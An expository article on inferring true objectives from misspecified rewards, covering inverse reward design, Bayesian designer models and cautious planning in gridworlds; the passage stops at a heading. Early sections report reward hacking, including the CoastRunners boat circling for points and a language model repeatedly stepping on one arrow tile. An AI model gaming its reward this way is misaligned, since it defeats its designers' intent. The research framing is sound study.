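# Gridworld experiments on inferring true objectives from misspecified rewards

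## Why written rewards miss what designers want

In reinforcement learning, a software agent looks for the behaviour that earns the most total reward, a number calculated by a rule that a designer writes. The rule rarely covers everything the designer cares about, so an agent that maximises the reward may do things that nobody wanted.

Between 2017 and 2021, a small group of researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, tried changing the agent instead of writing better rewards. Their agents treat a written reward as evidence of a goal they cannot observe, or look for such evidence in the state in which people have left the environment. The researchers ran most of their tests in gridworlds, which are simulated grids of square cells, often small enough for a reader to work out the best path by hand.

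### A grid of twelve cells

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) compares a gridworld to a chess board. The agent always stands in one cell and can move only to the four cells beside it. A grid might have two rows of six cells, with the agent starting at the left end of the bottom row and the target at the right end of that row. The four cells between them are grass, and the whole top row is dirt.

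The standard mathematical description of such a world is a Markov decision process (MDP), with five parts. The states are the situations the agent can be in, here the twelve cells. The actions are the moves up, down, left and right. The transitions give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. In this grid every move succeeds, except that a move off the edge leaves the agent in place. The reward assigns a number to each state. The horizon is the number of steps the agent has, say ten. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward.

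Designers seldom price a world cell by cell. They pick out features, which are measured properties of a state, and give each feature a weight. A path then earns the sum of its feature counts multiplied by their weights:

r(ξ; w) = w · φ(ξ)

Here ξ is a path, φ(ξ) is its feature counts, and w is the list of weights. The main Berkeley experiments all use rewards of this form, which are linear in the features.

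Suppose the target is worth +10, each dirt cell −1 and each grass cell −2. The straight route crosses four grass cells and earns 10 − 8 = 2. The detour along the top row crosses six dirt cells and no grass, and earns 10 − 6 = 4, so the agent takes the detour. If the designer had set grass at −1.2, the straight route would have earned 5.2 and the agent would have taken it instead. With dirt at −1, any weight on grass below −1.5 produces the detour, whether it is −2 or −20. A designer who checks the reward only in this grid will see the same good behaviour from all of these weights, and will have no reason to suspect that agents trained with them would behave differently from one another somewhere else.

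### Leaving things out, and measuring the wrong thing

The true reward is the scoring rule that captures what the designer wants. The agent never sees it, and usually nobody has written it down. The proxy reward is the rule the designer actually writes. Leike and colleagues built this split into their test worlds, which pair a visible reward with a hidden performance function that also counts safety. They concede that this can look unfair, since the agent's score depends on something it cannot observe. They reply that real deployments will put agents in the same position, and that some algorithms could still find the right behaviour. An algorithm can only do this if it gets information about the hidden part from something other than the visible reward.

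A negative side effect arises when the proxy reward omits a feature whose true weight is negative, in effect giving it a weight of zero. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the research agenda the term comes from, gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room. If the reward covers only moving the box, the robot is indifferent to everything else in the room and will cause a large disruption for a tiny gain on the task. The designer can add a penalty for any one kind of damage, but can hardly list every kind.

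Leike and colleagues built a gridworld in which the written reward omits something the designer cares about. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step, and a box blocks its way. On the shorter route, the agent pushes the box down to a spot where it can't move it back. On a longer route, it pushes the box to the right and can still move it back. A hidden performance function subtracts 5 points for a box stuck against a wall and 10 for one in a corner. The visible reward includes neither penalty, so an agent that maximises it takes the shorter route and traps the box.

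Reward hacking can occur even without such an omission. The designer rewards a measurable feature because it has correlated with success, but the correlation breaks down when an agent optimises hard for that feature. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose reward depends on how much bleach it uses. In an ordinary office, using more bleach means more cleaning, but a robot that maximises bleach use can pour it down the drain without cleaning anything.

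The best-known real case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to their reappearance. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) explains the case as a result of reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for intermediate steps so that it learns faster. These rewards made circling the optimal policy, so more training would not have corrected the behavior.

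The same failure occurs in language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave several models a text version of a boat-race grid, with arrow tiles marking a circuit. Under prompts that never stated the task, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off one arrow tile, collecting reward without advancing around the circuit, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

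### From the limited agent to the fallible designer

The formal study of reward design began with a different worry. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the reward that an agent learns from and the fitness by which its designer, or evolution, judges the result. They defined the optimal reward as the one whose agent achieves the highest expected fitness across a range of environments. Later papers call the search for it the reward design problem. In the notation of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), the best reward R* is the R that maximises

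E[F(A(R))]

where A(R) is the policy that results from training with reward R, and F is its fitness.

The best reward to give an agent can differ from the fitness its designer wants to maximize. Singh and colleagues showed this in Hungry-Thirsty, a six-by-six gridworld with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rises by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing directly, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every reward that beat the best one based on fitness alone included a penalty for thirst, and performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Some other rewards made the absence of thirst so valuable that the agent drank too much and ate too little.

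A perfect planner would not have needed this hint, because it could work out that meals depend on water, but the agent in the experiment was a simple trial-and-error learner. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Singh and Lewis make the general point that a designer can benefit from deliberately giving a limited agent goals that differ from the designer's own.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) kept the reward design problem but placed the limitation in the designer instead of the agent. The designer has a true reward in mind, imagines a particular world in which the agent will act, and picks a proxy reward that should lead to good behaviour there. An agent does well to follow the proxy when its difference from the true reward is a deliberate hint, but when the difference may be a mistake, the agent has reason to ask what the designer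 meant. Inverse reward design answers this by inferring the probable true reward from the proxy and the imagined world.

People make such mistakes even in small worlds. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 expert practitioners to write rewards for a version of the Hungry-Thirsty grid. Of these experts, 53 percent wrote a reward whose optimal policy departed significantly from what they intended. They tended to judge each situation in isolation, whereas a learning algorithm adds up rewards over time. For instance, a designer might give a bonus for being hungry but not thirsty because that state is halfway to a meal. If the bonus is large enough, the agent's best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. Booth and colleagues say their results empirically support inverse reward design. The results do support its premise that a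 written reward is an imperfect report of a goal. They offer less support for the details of the method, because the experts' errors had a pattern, and an agent that reasons about a designer's errors needs a fairly accurate model of that pattern.

Language models now write many rewards and typically outdo human designers on benchmark scores, but the rewards still miss what designers want. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated robot whose task was to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the benchmark's own reward, yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. On two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, nine of 67 trained policies passed 75 percent of the benchmark's reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both coauthors of the paper, but their taste can't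 easily explain why policies scripted to hop backwards or rock in place reached comparable scores.

### Working backwards from a choice

An agent that must recover a hidden goal needs a way to infer what people want from what they do. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) set out the basic problem of extracting the reward function behind observed, optimal behaviour. Pieter Abbeel and Ng applied the idea in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) to tasks such as driving, where people can show what they want more easily than they can write down how to weigh competing considerations.

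Observed behaviour narrows the set of possible rewards but seldom leaves just one. In the twelve-cell grid, suppose an observer sees someone take the longer route over dirt rather than cross the grass. If each dirt cell has a reward of −1 and the walker chose the best route, each grass cell must have a reward of −1.5 or lower for that walker, but the observer can't tell how much lower. If the reward for dirt is also unknown, the observer can't rule out a reward of zero everywhere, which would make all routes equally good.

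People also make poor choices, and a method that assumes perfection breaks at the first slip. The usual repair is to model a person as Boltzmann-rational. Such a person can choose any option, but chooses better ones exponentially more often:

P(c | r) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

The sum runs over all the available options, and β sets how reliably the person chooses the better ones. Suppose the detour is worth 4 to the walker and the only other route, the straight one, is worth 2. The walker takes the detour 88 percent of the time with β = 1, 55 percent with β = 0.1, and 50 percent with β = 0. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) justify the formula on the grounds that it adds the fewest further assumptions about someone who, on average, comes within a fixed margin of the best reward.

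An observer can use Bayes' rule with this model of choice to infer a walker's reward. The rule multiplies the initial probability of each candidate reward by the probability of the observed choice under that candidate, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. For example, an observer might consider two candidates. The first gives −2 per cell of grass, and a walker with this reward would take the detour with probability 0.88. The second gives −1 per cell for grass and dirt alike, which makes the straight route worth 6 and lowers the probability of the detour to 0.12. The observer initially gives the first candidate a 20 percent chance. Its posterior probability is 65 percent after one detour and 93 percent after a second. If the detour were equally likely under both candidates, seeing it would not help the observer tell which was right.

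Jeon and colleagues show the same limit in a grid with a rug. A person compares two paths to a goal, one across the rug and one around it, and prefers the path around. This preference rules out every reward under which walking on the rug is good, but it gives no information about the value of the goal, because both paths end there. They claim more broadly that demonstrations, comparisons, written proxy rewards and even the state of a room all fit one formula and differ only in the set of options the person chose from. Often nobody states those options, so the agent has to assume what else the person could have done, and a wrong assumption can lead it to infer the wrong reward.

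### From a 2016 agenda to the Berkeley experiments

The box-moving robot comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a June 2016 paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper deals with accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design, and describes five problems to study experimentally. Two of these, side effects and reward hacking, come from a wrong objective. The other three are objectives that are impractical to check often, dangerous exploration during learning, and conditions that differ from those of training.

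In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues briefly suggested reward uncertainty as a remedy for side effects. An agent could consider a range of possible rewards, weighted towards the view that random changes to the world are more likely to be bad than good, which might make it reluctant to disturb things. They also proposed a first experiment in a toy world with a simple goal, such as moving a block, and many obstacles. The agent should learn to avoid damaging the obstacles without being told to, and the layout would change every episode.

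The Berkeley researchers took up both suggestions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what kind of uncertainty an agent should have, and linked the answer to the environment the designer had in mind. They tested this in a gridworld whose designer had forgotten about lava. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) began by observing that a reward has to cover both what to do and the much larger set of things not to do. People forget the second part because their surroundings already satisfy it. An unbroken vase in a room they cross every day is therefore also evidence of what they want.

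Leike and colleagues described the 2017 results as promising on toy problems. They also justified using toy problems by arguing that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in a grid is unlikely to behave safely in a real setting, where testing is much harder. Failure in a grid is therefore strong evidence against a method, but success is weaker evidence in its favor because it may depend heavily on what the researchers supplied. In these experiments, that could include the features, the transitions and the set of candidate rewards. For each experiment, the question is what it established and how far its results would hold for an agent without such help.

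## A designed reward as evidence of intent

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduce inverse reward design with the example of an engineer, Alice, who is building a robot called Rob. She wants Rob to reach a target location reliably, and she expects it to cross mostly grass lawns and dirt paths. She trains a perception system to recognise those terrains, then writes a reward that favours reaching the target quickly and avoiding grass where possible. Rob then comes across lava. The perception system was not trained on lava, so its classification is meaningless and the resulting reward is arbitrary, which means Rob may drive straight into the lava.

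Alice wrote her reward for a world without lava and never decided that lava was harmless, but Rob applied the reward to a world with lava. The conference abstract by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gives a more everyday example, in which a designer writes a driving reward with clean roads in mind and the car later drives too fast on snow.

A robot that doubted every part of its reward equally would also doubt whether to go to the target, and would be of little use to Alice. It needs to know which parts to trust, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer this from the environment for which she wrote the reward. Alice watched Rob choose between grass and dirt there, so a bad weight on grass would probably have shown up in its behaviour, but a bad weight on lava could not have, because that environment contained no lava.

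### The inference problem

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell describes inverse reward design (IRD) as a game with two turns. The person first looks at a training environment and picks a proxy reward. The robot then goes to a new environment, which the person did not know about, and tries to earn as much true reward as it can.

The person's turn is a version of the reward design problem of Singh and colleagues, with a fallible designer. It has four parts:

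- the true reward r*, which the designer knows at least implicitly
- the training environment M̃, an MDP without its reward
- the set of proxy rewards that the designer could write
- an agent model π, which gives the probability of each path when an agent acts on a given proxy in M̃

The designer may not find the best proxy for M̃, but the method assumes that she comes close.

The robot has to work backwards from the proxy to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up paper, spells out what else the robot has to know, including the set of proxies the designer chose from and the behaviour each would produce. The robot also needs a set of candidate true rewards and a prior probability for each. The solution is a posterior over the candidates, which is more useful than a single best guess because it shows where plausible candidates disagree.

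The training environment can be literal or imagined. Hadfield-Menell's example of a literal one is a company that makes robots for tidying living rooms. The company might fill a warehouse with mock interiors and hire roboticists to adjust the reward until the robots behave well there, so it would know exactly what the training environment was. An imagined environment is the designer's mental picture of where the robot will go and how it will respond to a reward. The robot has to estimate that picture, much as an employee has to guess what circumstances a manager had in mind when giving an instruction.

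Hadfield-Menell and colleagues link the true reward to the proxy through Assumption 1, under which the designer is more likely to write a proxy the more true reward an agent acting on it would earn in the training environment M̃. The assumption concerns behaviour, so the proxy's weights need not resemble the true ones. A designer is still likely to choose a proxy with badly wrong weights if an agent acting on it does what the designer wants in training. The same proxy can lead to disaster in any other environment without contradicting the assumption.

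### The designer model

To turn Assumption 1 into a probability, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the Boltzmann formula twice. They start with the designer's expectations about the agent. She expects an agent with proxy weights w̃ to take path ξ with probability

π(ξ | w̃, M̃) ∝ exp(w̃ · φ(ξ))

Averaging the feature counts over these paths gives φ̃, the feature counts that the designer can expect from writing w̃.

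The formula then applies to the designer's own choice. A designer with true weights w* writes the proxy w̃ with probability

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃)

The product w* · φ̃ is the expected true reward of the behaviour that the proxy induces. Here β describes the designer's reliability.

The weights in the proxy affect this probability only through φ̃, the behaviour they produce in training. Since Alice's training environment has no lava, proxies that give lava a weight of 0, +5 or −50 all produce the same paths, so they count as the same evidence. This stops Rob from trusting an accidental zero. The drawback is that Rob would also ignore a −50 that Alice had chosen deliberately with lava in mind.

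The agent model can in principle be any rule that maps proxies to behaviour, not just the Boltzmann model, as Hadfield-Menell notes in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a doctoral thesis that restates the method. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) uses an agent that follows an optimal path for the proxy, which is easier to work through by hand.

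Bayes' rule turns the designer model around. The posterior probability of a candidate w is

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(β w · φ̃) / Z̃(w)] × P(w)

where P(w) is the prior and

Z̃(w) = ∫ exp(β w · φ̃(v)) dv

with v running over all the proxies that the designer could have written. The numerator measures how good the designer's proxy would have been for someone who wanted w. The normalising constant Z̃(w) adds up the same quantity for every available proxy. The fraction is therefore the probability that someone who wanted w would have picked this proxy over the others.

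### Three candidate rewards

Suppose the training environment has two routes to the target. Route 1 crosses six cells of dirt. Route 2 is shorter and crosses two cells of dirt and two of grass. The designer must choose between two proxies, one that leads the agent along route 1 and one that leads it along route 2. Her reliability is β = 1. She chooses the proxy that leads to route 1.

The agent considers three candidates for the true reward. Candidates A and B both give −1 for dirt and −3 for grass, but A gives +10 for lava and B gives −10. Candidate C gives −1 for dirt and nothing for grass or lava. The agent starts with a prior of one third on each candidate.

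| Candidate | Dirt | Grass | Lava | Route 1 | Route 2 | Likelihood of the proxy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −3 | +10 | −6 | −8 | 0.881 | 0.495 |
| B | −1 | −3 | −10 | −6 | −8 | 0.881 | 0.495 |
| C | −1 | 0 | 0 | −6 | −2 | 0.018 | 0.010 |

Under A, route 1 is worth −6 and route 2 is worth −8, because two dirt cells cost 2 and two grass cells cost 6. The probability that a designer with this true reward would write the route 1 proxy is

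exp(−6) / [exp(−6) + exp(−8)] = 0.881

The calculation for B is identical, because neither route touches lava. Under C, route 2 is worth −2 and a designer would much rather have the agent take it. The probability that she would write the route 1 proxy anyway is

exp(−6) / [exp(−6) + exp(−2)] = 0.018

Dividing each likelihood by their sum, 1.780, gives the posteriors in the table.

The agent has learned that grass is bad, because the designer would almost certainly have written the other proxy if grass had been harmless. It has learned nothing about lava. The two remaining candidates are equally probable, and their weights on lava differ by 20 points. The average weight on lava is 0 both before and after the agent sees the proxy.

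The probability of a lava weight of exactly 0 has fallen from a third to 1 percent, but only because C, the one candidate with that weight, failed on grass. If the agent also considered a candidate D with −1 for dirt, −3 for grass and 0 for lava, then A, B and D would each have a posterior of about 0.33.

An agent that planned with the average of these candidate rewards would treat lava as neutral ground and might well drive through it. Hadfield-Menell makes this point in the AXRP interview, noting that, as far as the robot can tell, the strange terrain might be a magic carpet that would carry it straight to the gold. The inference makes Rob uncertain about lava, but Rob avoids it only by also planning cautiously.

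How much the agent learns about grass depends on β, which sets how reliable it assumes the designer to be. With β = 0.1, the likelihoods are 0.55 for A and B and 0.40 for C, so C still has a posterior probability of 27 percent. With β = 0, the agent treats the proxy as random, and all three candidates stay at a probability of one third.

### Why the normalising constant is hard to compute

The numerator in the example is exp(−6) for all three candidates, because the designer's proxy leads the agent through six cells of dirt and every candidate gives dirt the same reward. The agent therefore learned about grass only from the denominator, Z̃(w), which compares the chosen proxy with the one the designer passed over. Without Z̃(w), the agent's posterior would have been the same as its prior.

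Many Bayesian calculations can leave out the normalising constant because it is the same for every candidate and disappears when the results are rescaled to add up to one. Z̃(w) has to be kept because it depends on the candidate true reward w. A conference reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper mistook it for the ordinary constant, which sums over true rewards rather than proxies, and worried about "substantial confusion here at the core idea of the whole paper". The reviewer changed the score after the authors clarified the section.

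The sum is easy to compute with two proxies, but a real designer can choose any combination of weights, so the sum runs over an infinite or very large finite set. Each term also requires solving a planning problem in the training environment to find the feature counts that the proxy would produce. Statisticians call this sort of likelihood doubly intractable, because the agent can't calculate exactly how probable the proxy is under even one candidate objective, and it must still compare all the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two ways to avoid the exact calculation.

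#### Sampling other proxies

The agent can draw a limited number N of proxies w₀, w₁ and so on, plan with each of them in the training environment, and record the feature counts φᵢ that result. It then replaces the integral with a sum:

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w · φ_w) + Σ exp(β w · φᵢ)

The extra term at the front uses φ_w, the feature counts the agent would produce by optimising the candidate w itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found experimentally that including it helped. Hadfield-Menell later suggested that this is because the largest term in a sum of exponentials often approximates the whole sum reasonably well, and no achievable behaviour scores higher under w than the behaviour that is optimal for w.

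Without that term, the estimated probability in the example can exceed 1. Suppose the agent draws a single proxy and it happens to lead to route 2. For candidate A, the estimate of the constant would be exp(−8), so the estimated probability of the designer's proxy would be exp(−6) / exp(−8), or about 7.4. Including the term gives 0.881 again.

The agent plans only once for each sampled proxy and can reuse the result for every candidate. But each new candidate needs its own φ_w, so the method has to solve about one planning problem per candidate. This is feasible in a small grid but quickly becomes the bottleneck in a larger world.

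The result also depends on which proxies the designer could have written. Suppose there were ten, nine of which led to route 1 and one to route 2. A designer who wanted C might then easily have chosen a route 1 proxy by mistake, since there are so many of them. The posterior for C rises from 1 percent to nearly 7 percent, although the designer's proxy and the resulting behaviour are unchanged.

#### Pretending to have seen demonstrations

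The other approximation sums over paths instead of proxies:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(w · φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

With this constant, the calculation becomes maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. The agent solves the training environment with the proxy as its reward and records the average feature counts φ̃. It then infers the reward as if a person had given it β demonstrations with those feature counts. The more the agent trusts the designer, the more demonstrations it assumes.

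In the two-route example with β = 1, this method gives exactly the same posterior as the full model, because there is one proxy for each path. At higher values of β, the two methods can disagree. For example, suppose two rewards both give dirt −1, but one gives grass −2.5 and the other gives it −20. Route 1 is better under both. With β = 10, the full model gives the route 1 proxy a probability above 0.9999 under either reward, so seeing that proxy hardly helps distinguish them. With ten pretend demonstrations, the reward with grass at −20 comes out about 23 times as likely as the one with grass at −2.5.

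A reliable designer who writes one proxy reveals only that route 1 is better, whereas ten error-prone walkers who all take route 1 suggest that it is much better. An agent that uses pretend demonstrations can therefore become too sure that grass is terrible if it assumes the designer is very reliable. The agent learns nothing about lava from either method.

### What a shift in the features leaves unchanged

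According to Proposition 1 of the paper, the posterior stays the same if the feature counts of every path in the training environment shift by the same fixed amount. This holds for both the full model and the version with pretend demonstrations.

Suppose both routes in the example begin with five extra cells of dirt. Under A, route 1 is now worth −11 and route 2 is worth −13. The difference is still 2, so the likelihood is still 0.881. Under C, the routes drop to −11 and −7, and the difference and likelihood are also unchanged.

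The proof follows the same steps. A fixed shift φ₀ adds the same amount to the reward of every path, so an agent acting on any given proxy behaves as it did before. The numerator of the posterior and every term in the normalising constant are multiplied by exp(β w · φ₀), which cancels, leaving the posterior unchanged.

This limits what the agent can learn from a proxy to differences between the things it could have done in training. A choice between routes to the same target, such as the paths around and across the rug, gives no evidence about how much the target is worth. For the same reason, adding a constant to the value of every path gives a reward that fits the evidence equally well. This does not matter when the agent compares paths under a single reward, but it is a problem for cautious planning, which compares values across several rewards and so needs a common reference point.

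### Are rewards with the same training behaviour equally likely?

In their introduction, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that two rewards which would produce similar behaviour in training should be treated as equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote. This is exactly right for the likelihoods of A and B, because both give every training route the same value, so every term in the calculation matches. It is also right for two rewards whose values in training differ only by a constant.

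The posterior also depends on the prior. When two candidates have the same likelihood, their odds relative to each other don't change. Suppose the agent believes that unfamiliar terrain is usually dangerous, and gives B a prior of 60 percent and A and C 20 percent each. After seeing the proxy, it gives B about 75 percent, A about 25 percent and C less than 1 percent, so B is still three times as probable as A. The average weight on lava is now about −5 instead of 0, so even an agent that plans by the average has a reason to go around it.

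If the priors on A and B were swapped, the average would be about +5, and the agent would go out of its way to reach the lava. The proxy could not correct this. The two candidates end up equally likely only if the agent considered them equally likely to begin with, so its behavior on terrain that never appeared in training depends heavily on the choice of prior.

The reviewer who had trouble with the normalising constant also asked what to do about the prior, while accepting that no answer would be universal. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that the researchers had used a Gaussian prior, the symmetrical bell curve, because they were "being lazy", and that a better one would allow for rare but very bad outcomes. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that such a prior would have to be skewed towards bad values, because making extreme values more likely on both sides would not help.

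The claim is also too loose if "similar behaviour" means only that the same route is best. The rewards with grass at −2.5 and −20 both favour route 1, but with β = 1 the likelihood of the designer's proxy is 0.73 under the milder reward and almost 1 under the harsher one. The likelihoods differ because writing the wrong proxy loses the designer only one point under the milder reward but 36 under the harsher one, and designers make the larger mistake less often. Two rewards give the same likelihood for every β only if the alternatives are worse by the same amount under both. A and B meet this condition because they differ only on something that no training path could reach.

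### Observing a reward instead of behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent observes a person's behaviour, such as walking around the grass, whereas in IRD it is given a reward function that the person wrote and has to work out what behaviour that reward would have produced in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see the two methods as complementary.

The distinction still matters when the approximation with pretend demonstrations turns the reward back into behaviour, because the agent generates that behaviour itself. The person doesn't have to be able to perform the task, which is useful for machines that people cannot easily operate. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives the example of a robot arm with seven joints. Nobody can control its motors directly, so in practice people specify a series of points for the arm to pass through and leave the movements between them to a controller.

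Hadfield-Menell makes this argument more formally in the thesis. Suppose an agent has three options with feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No choice of weights makes the middle option better than both of the others, so Hadfield-Menell calls it dominated. If a person picks a dominated option, perhaps because the alternatives were hard to carry out, an agent that infers a reward and then optimises it has no good reason to do what the person did. A person who communicates by writing a reward avoids this problem, because any behaviour that comes from optimising a reward is the best behaviour for that reward.

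The two methods also make different assumptions about what the person is trying to do. Standard IRL assumes that people act for their own immediate purposes, as if they did not know a robot was watching. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell describes a robot that infers a reward from someone's morning routine and naively optimises it for itself, so it washes its own face and tries to drink the coffee. A reward designer, by contrast, writes the reward for the robot and has already thought about what the robot should do with it.

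That argument supports using rewards as evidence, but it doesn't show that they contain more information than demonstrations. In the two-route example, the agent would have learned as much about grass from seeing a person take route 1 as it did from the proxy. The practical advantage of rewards is that designers write them anyway, and a literal agent takes everything in them at face value.

### Interpreting a reward like an utterance

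Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare IRD to pragmatics, the study of how people interpret an utterance by considering what the speaker could have said instead. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are. The sentence does not strictly imply this, but a speaker who meant all of them would normally have said so.

Recent models of this process begin with an imaginary literal listener, who takes words at their standard meaning. A speaker chooses words with that listener in mind, and a pragmatic listener reasons backwards from the words to what the speaker probably meant. In IRD, the literal listener corresponds to an agent that maximises the proxy as written, the speaker to the designer, and the pragmatic listener to the agent that infers a posterior. The proxies the designer could have written but did not are like the unused word "all". A designer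 who wanted candidate C would have written the proxy that leads across the grass.

The comparison is less exact when the speaker leaves something out. People often draw conclusions from silence in conversation, but Alice's silence about lava supports no conclusion about lava, because nothing she could have written about it would have changed what happened in training. Her purpose also differs from that of a speaker in the standard models, who tries to convey a meaning. Alice wants a robot to behave well and may not care whether its beliefs about her goals are accurate.

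*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) builds a model of language on this second purpose. In the model, an expert advises a novice mushroom picker, choosing the words that will bring the novice the highest reward. Each patch contains three of the nine kinds of mushroom. The expert can give an instruction to pick a particular kind, or a description that assigns a value to a feature such as being spotted. The expert can see the first patch but not the later ones. The number of patches the expert plans for is called the horizon.

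With a horizon of one, the expert, like Alice, only has to produce good behaviour in a single known environment. The expert may even exaggerate or say something false about a feature if that leads the novice to the right mushroom in that patch. A proxy reward can likewise have the wrong weights and still produce the right behaviour in training. With longer horizons, the expert also has to think about patches that nobody has seen yet, something the designer in IRD never does. In simulations, experts who planned for more than two patches always gave descriptions.

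A novice who knows the horizon and reasons backwards from the expert's words is doing inverse reward design. Sumers and colleagues found that this helped most on later patches when the expert had been thinking mainly of the first one, because a literal novice then applied advice meant for the first patch to the later ones. But when the expert had only the first patch in mind and the novice assumed a longer horizon, the novice read too much into the advice and did worse than one who took it literally. A novice who treated the horizon as unknown avoided this loss but drew more conservative conclusions. The speakers and listeners were all simulated, and Sumers and colleagues left checking the speaker model against what people say to later work. Rob would similarly read too much into Alice's reward if he assumed that she had considered lava when she had only thought about grass and dirt.

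## Lavaland: cautious planning and what the tests measured

Given Alice's proxy, Rob considers candidates A and B equally probable and C very unlikely. A and B give the same rewards for dirt and grass, but A gives +10 for lava and B gives −10. Rob now has to pick a path through a world that contains lava, so it needs a rule for comparing paths whose true value it doesn't know.

Suppose the new world has two routes to the target. The short route crosses three cells of dirt and one of lava, and the long route crosses six cells of dirt.

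| Route | Under A | Under B | Under C | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (3 dirt, 1 lava) | 7 | −13 | −3 | about −3 | −13 |
| Long (6 dirt) | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

The average weights each candidate by its posterior probability. A planner that maximises the average crosses the lava, because crossing scores −3 and going round scores −6. A planner that maximises the worst case goes round, because the worst case is −6 for that route and −13 for crossing.

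### Why averaging throws the uncertainty away

When rewards are linear in the weights, the average value of a path is the same as its value under the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning by the average is therefore the same as planning with one fixed reward, and ignores the uncertainty in the inferred weights. In the example, the average weight on lava is still 0, so Rob would act much like the literal agent. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that, in practice, maximising the average isn't much different from optimising the proxy, although it can help when the proxy isn't the most probable reward.

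The long route has three more cells of dirt, so it would be the better choice only if the average weight on lava were below −3. That would require a prior probability of about 65 percent on B.

Caution is an extra assumption that the researchers added to the inference. Standard decision theory recommends maximising expected value, and Daniel Filan pressed this point in the AXRP interview. Hadfield-Menell replied that people know the world contains catastrophes and dead ends, which the model leaves out. Cautious planning uses that knowledge without requiring anyone to write it down as a detailed prior. Hadfield-Menell also suggested that a planner always works with a simplified picture of the world, and that a conservative plan in that picture may do better on average in the real world. But Hadfield-Menell offered no proof of this, and was still curious about when caution would be the right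 policy.

### Two ways to plan for the worst

With only three candidates, Rob can check them all. With a continuous range of weights it can't, so it draws a sample of candidates w₁, w₂ and so on from the posterior and looks for the path with the best worst case among them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two versions of this rule. In the first, a single candidate has to account for the whole path:

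max over ξ of [ min over i of wᵢ · φ(ξ) ]

In the second, the planner picks the worst candidate afresh at each step:

max over ξ of [ Σ min over i of wᵢ · φ(sₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the cell the agent occupies at step t, and the sum runs over the steps of the path.

The two rules give the same scores to the routes in the table, because no candidate gives any cell on them a lower reward than B does. The scores differ when the lowest rewards for different cells come from different candidates. Suppose the world also contains ice, and Rob has two candidates. One gives −10 for lava and +10 for ice, and the other gives +10 for lava and −10 for ice. Crossing one cell of each adds up to 0 under either candidate, so the whole-path rule gives the pair a score of 0. The step-by-step rule subtracts 10 for each cell, although neither candidate gives both a negative reward.

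The step-by-step rule is always at least as cautious as the whole-path rule, since the sum of each cell's worst value can't be more than the path's worst total. It is also easier to compute. Once the agent has found each cell's worst value, it can use those values as the reward in an ordinary planner. Under the whole-path rule, the value of a cell depends on the rest of the path, so the problem is no longer a standard MDP and the agent needs another method, such as linear programming.

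The step-by-step rule was substantially more robust in the researchers' tests, and they suspect that this was a side effect of sampling. The whole-path rule recognises a dangerous path only if a single sampled candidate gives a negative weight to every dangerous terrain on it, whereas the step-by-step rule can use a different candidate for each terrain. For example, suppose there are four unfamiliar terrains, and each sampled candidate has an independent 50 percent chance of giving each of them a negative weight. With ten samples, there is a 48 percent chance that at least one candidate gives all four a negative weight, but an over 99 percent chance that each terrain gets a negative weight from at least one candidate.

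Sample size also affects how cautious the agent is. Hadfield-Menell connects the sampled minimum to Value-at-Risk, a financial measure based on a low percentile of possible outcomes. The lowest of ten samples falls on average at about the 9th percentile, and the lowest of 100 at about the 1st. A small sample can miss a rare catastrophe. If lava is deadly in 1 percent of the posterior, ten samples have about a 10 percent chance of including a candidate in which it is deadly, and 100 samples have about a 63 percent chance.

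### Why the worst case needs a reference point

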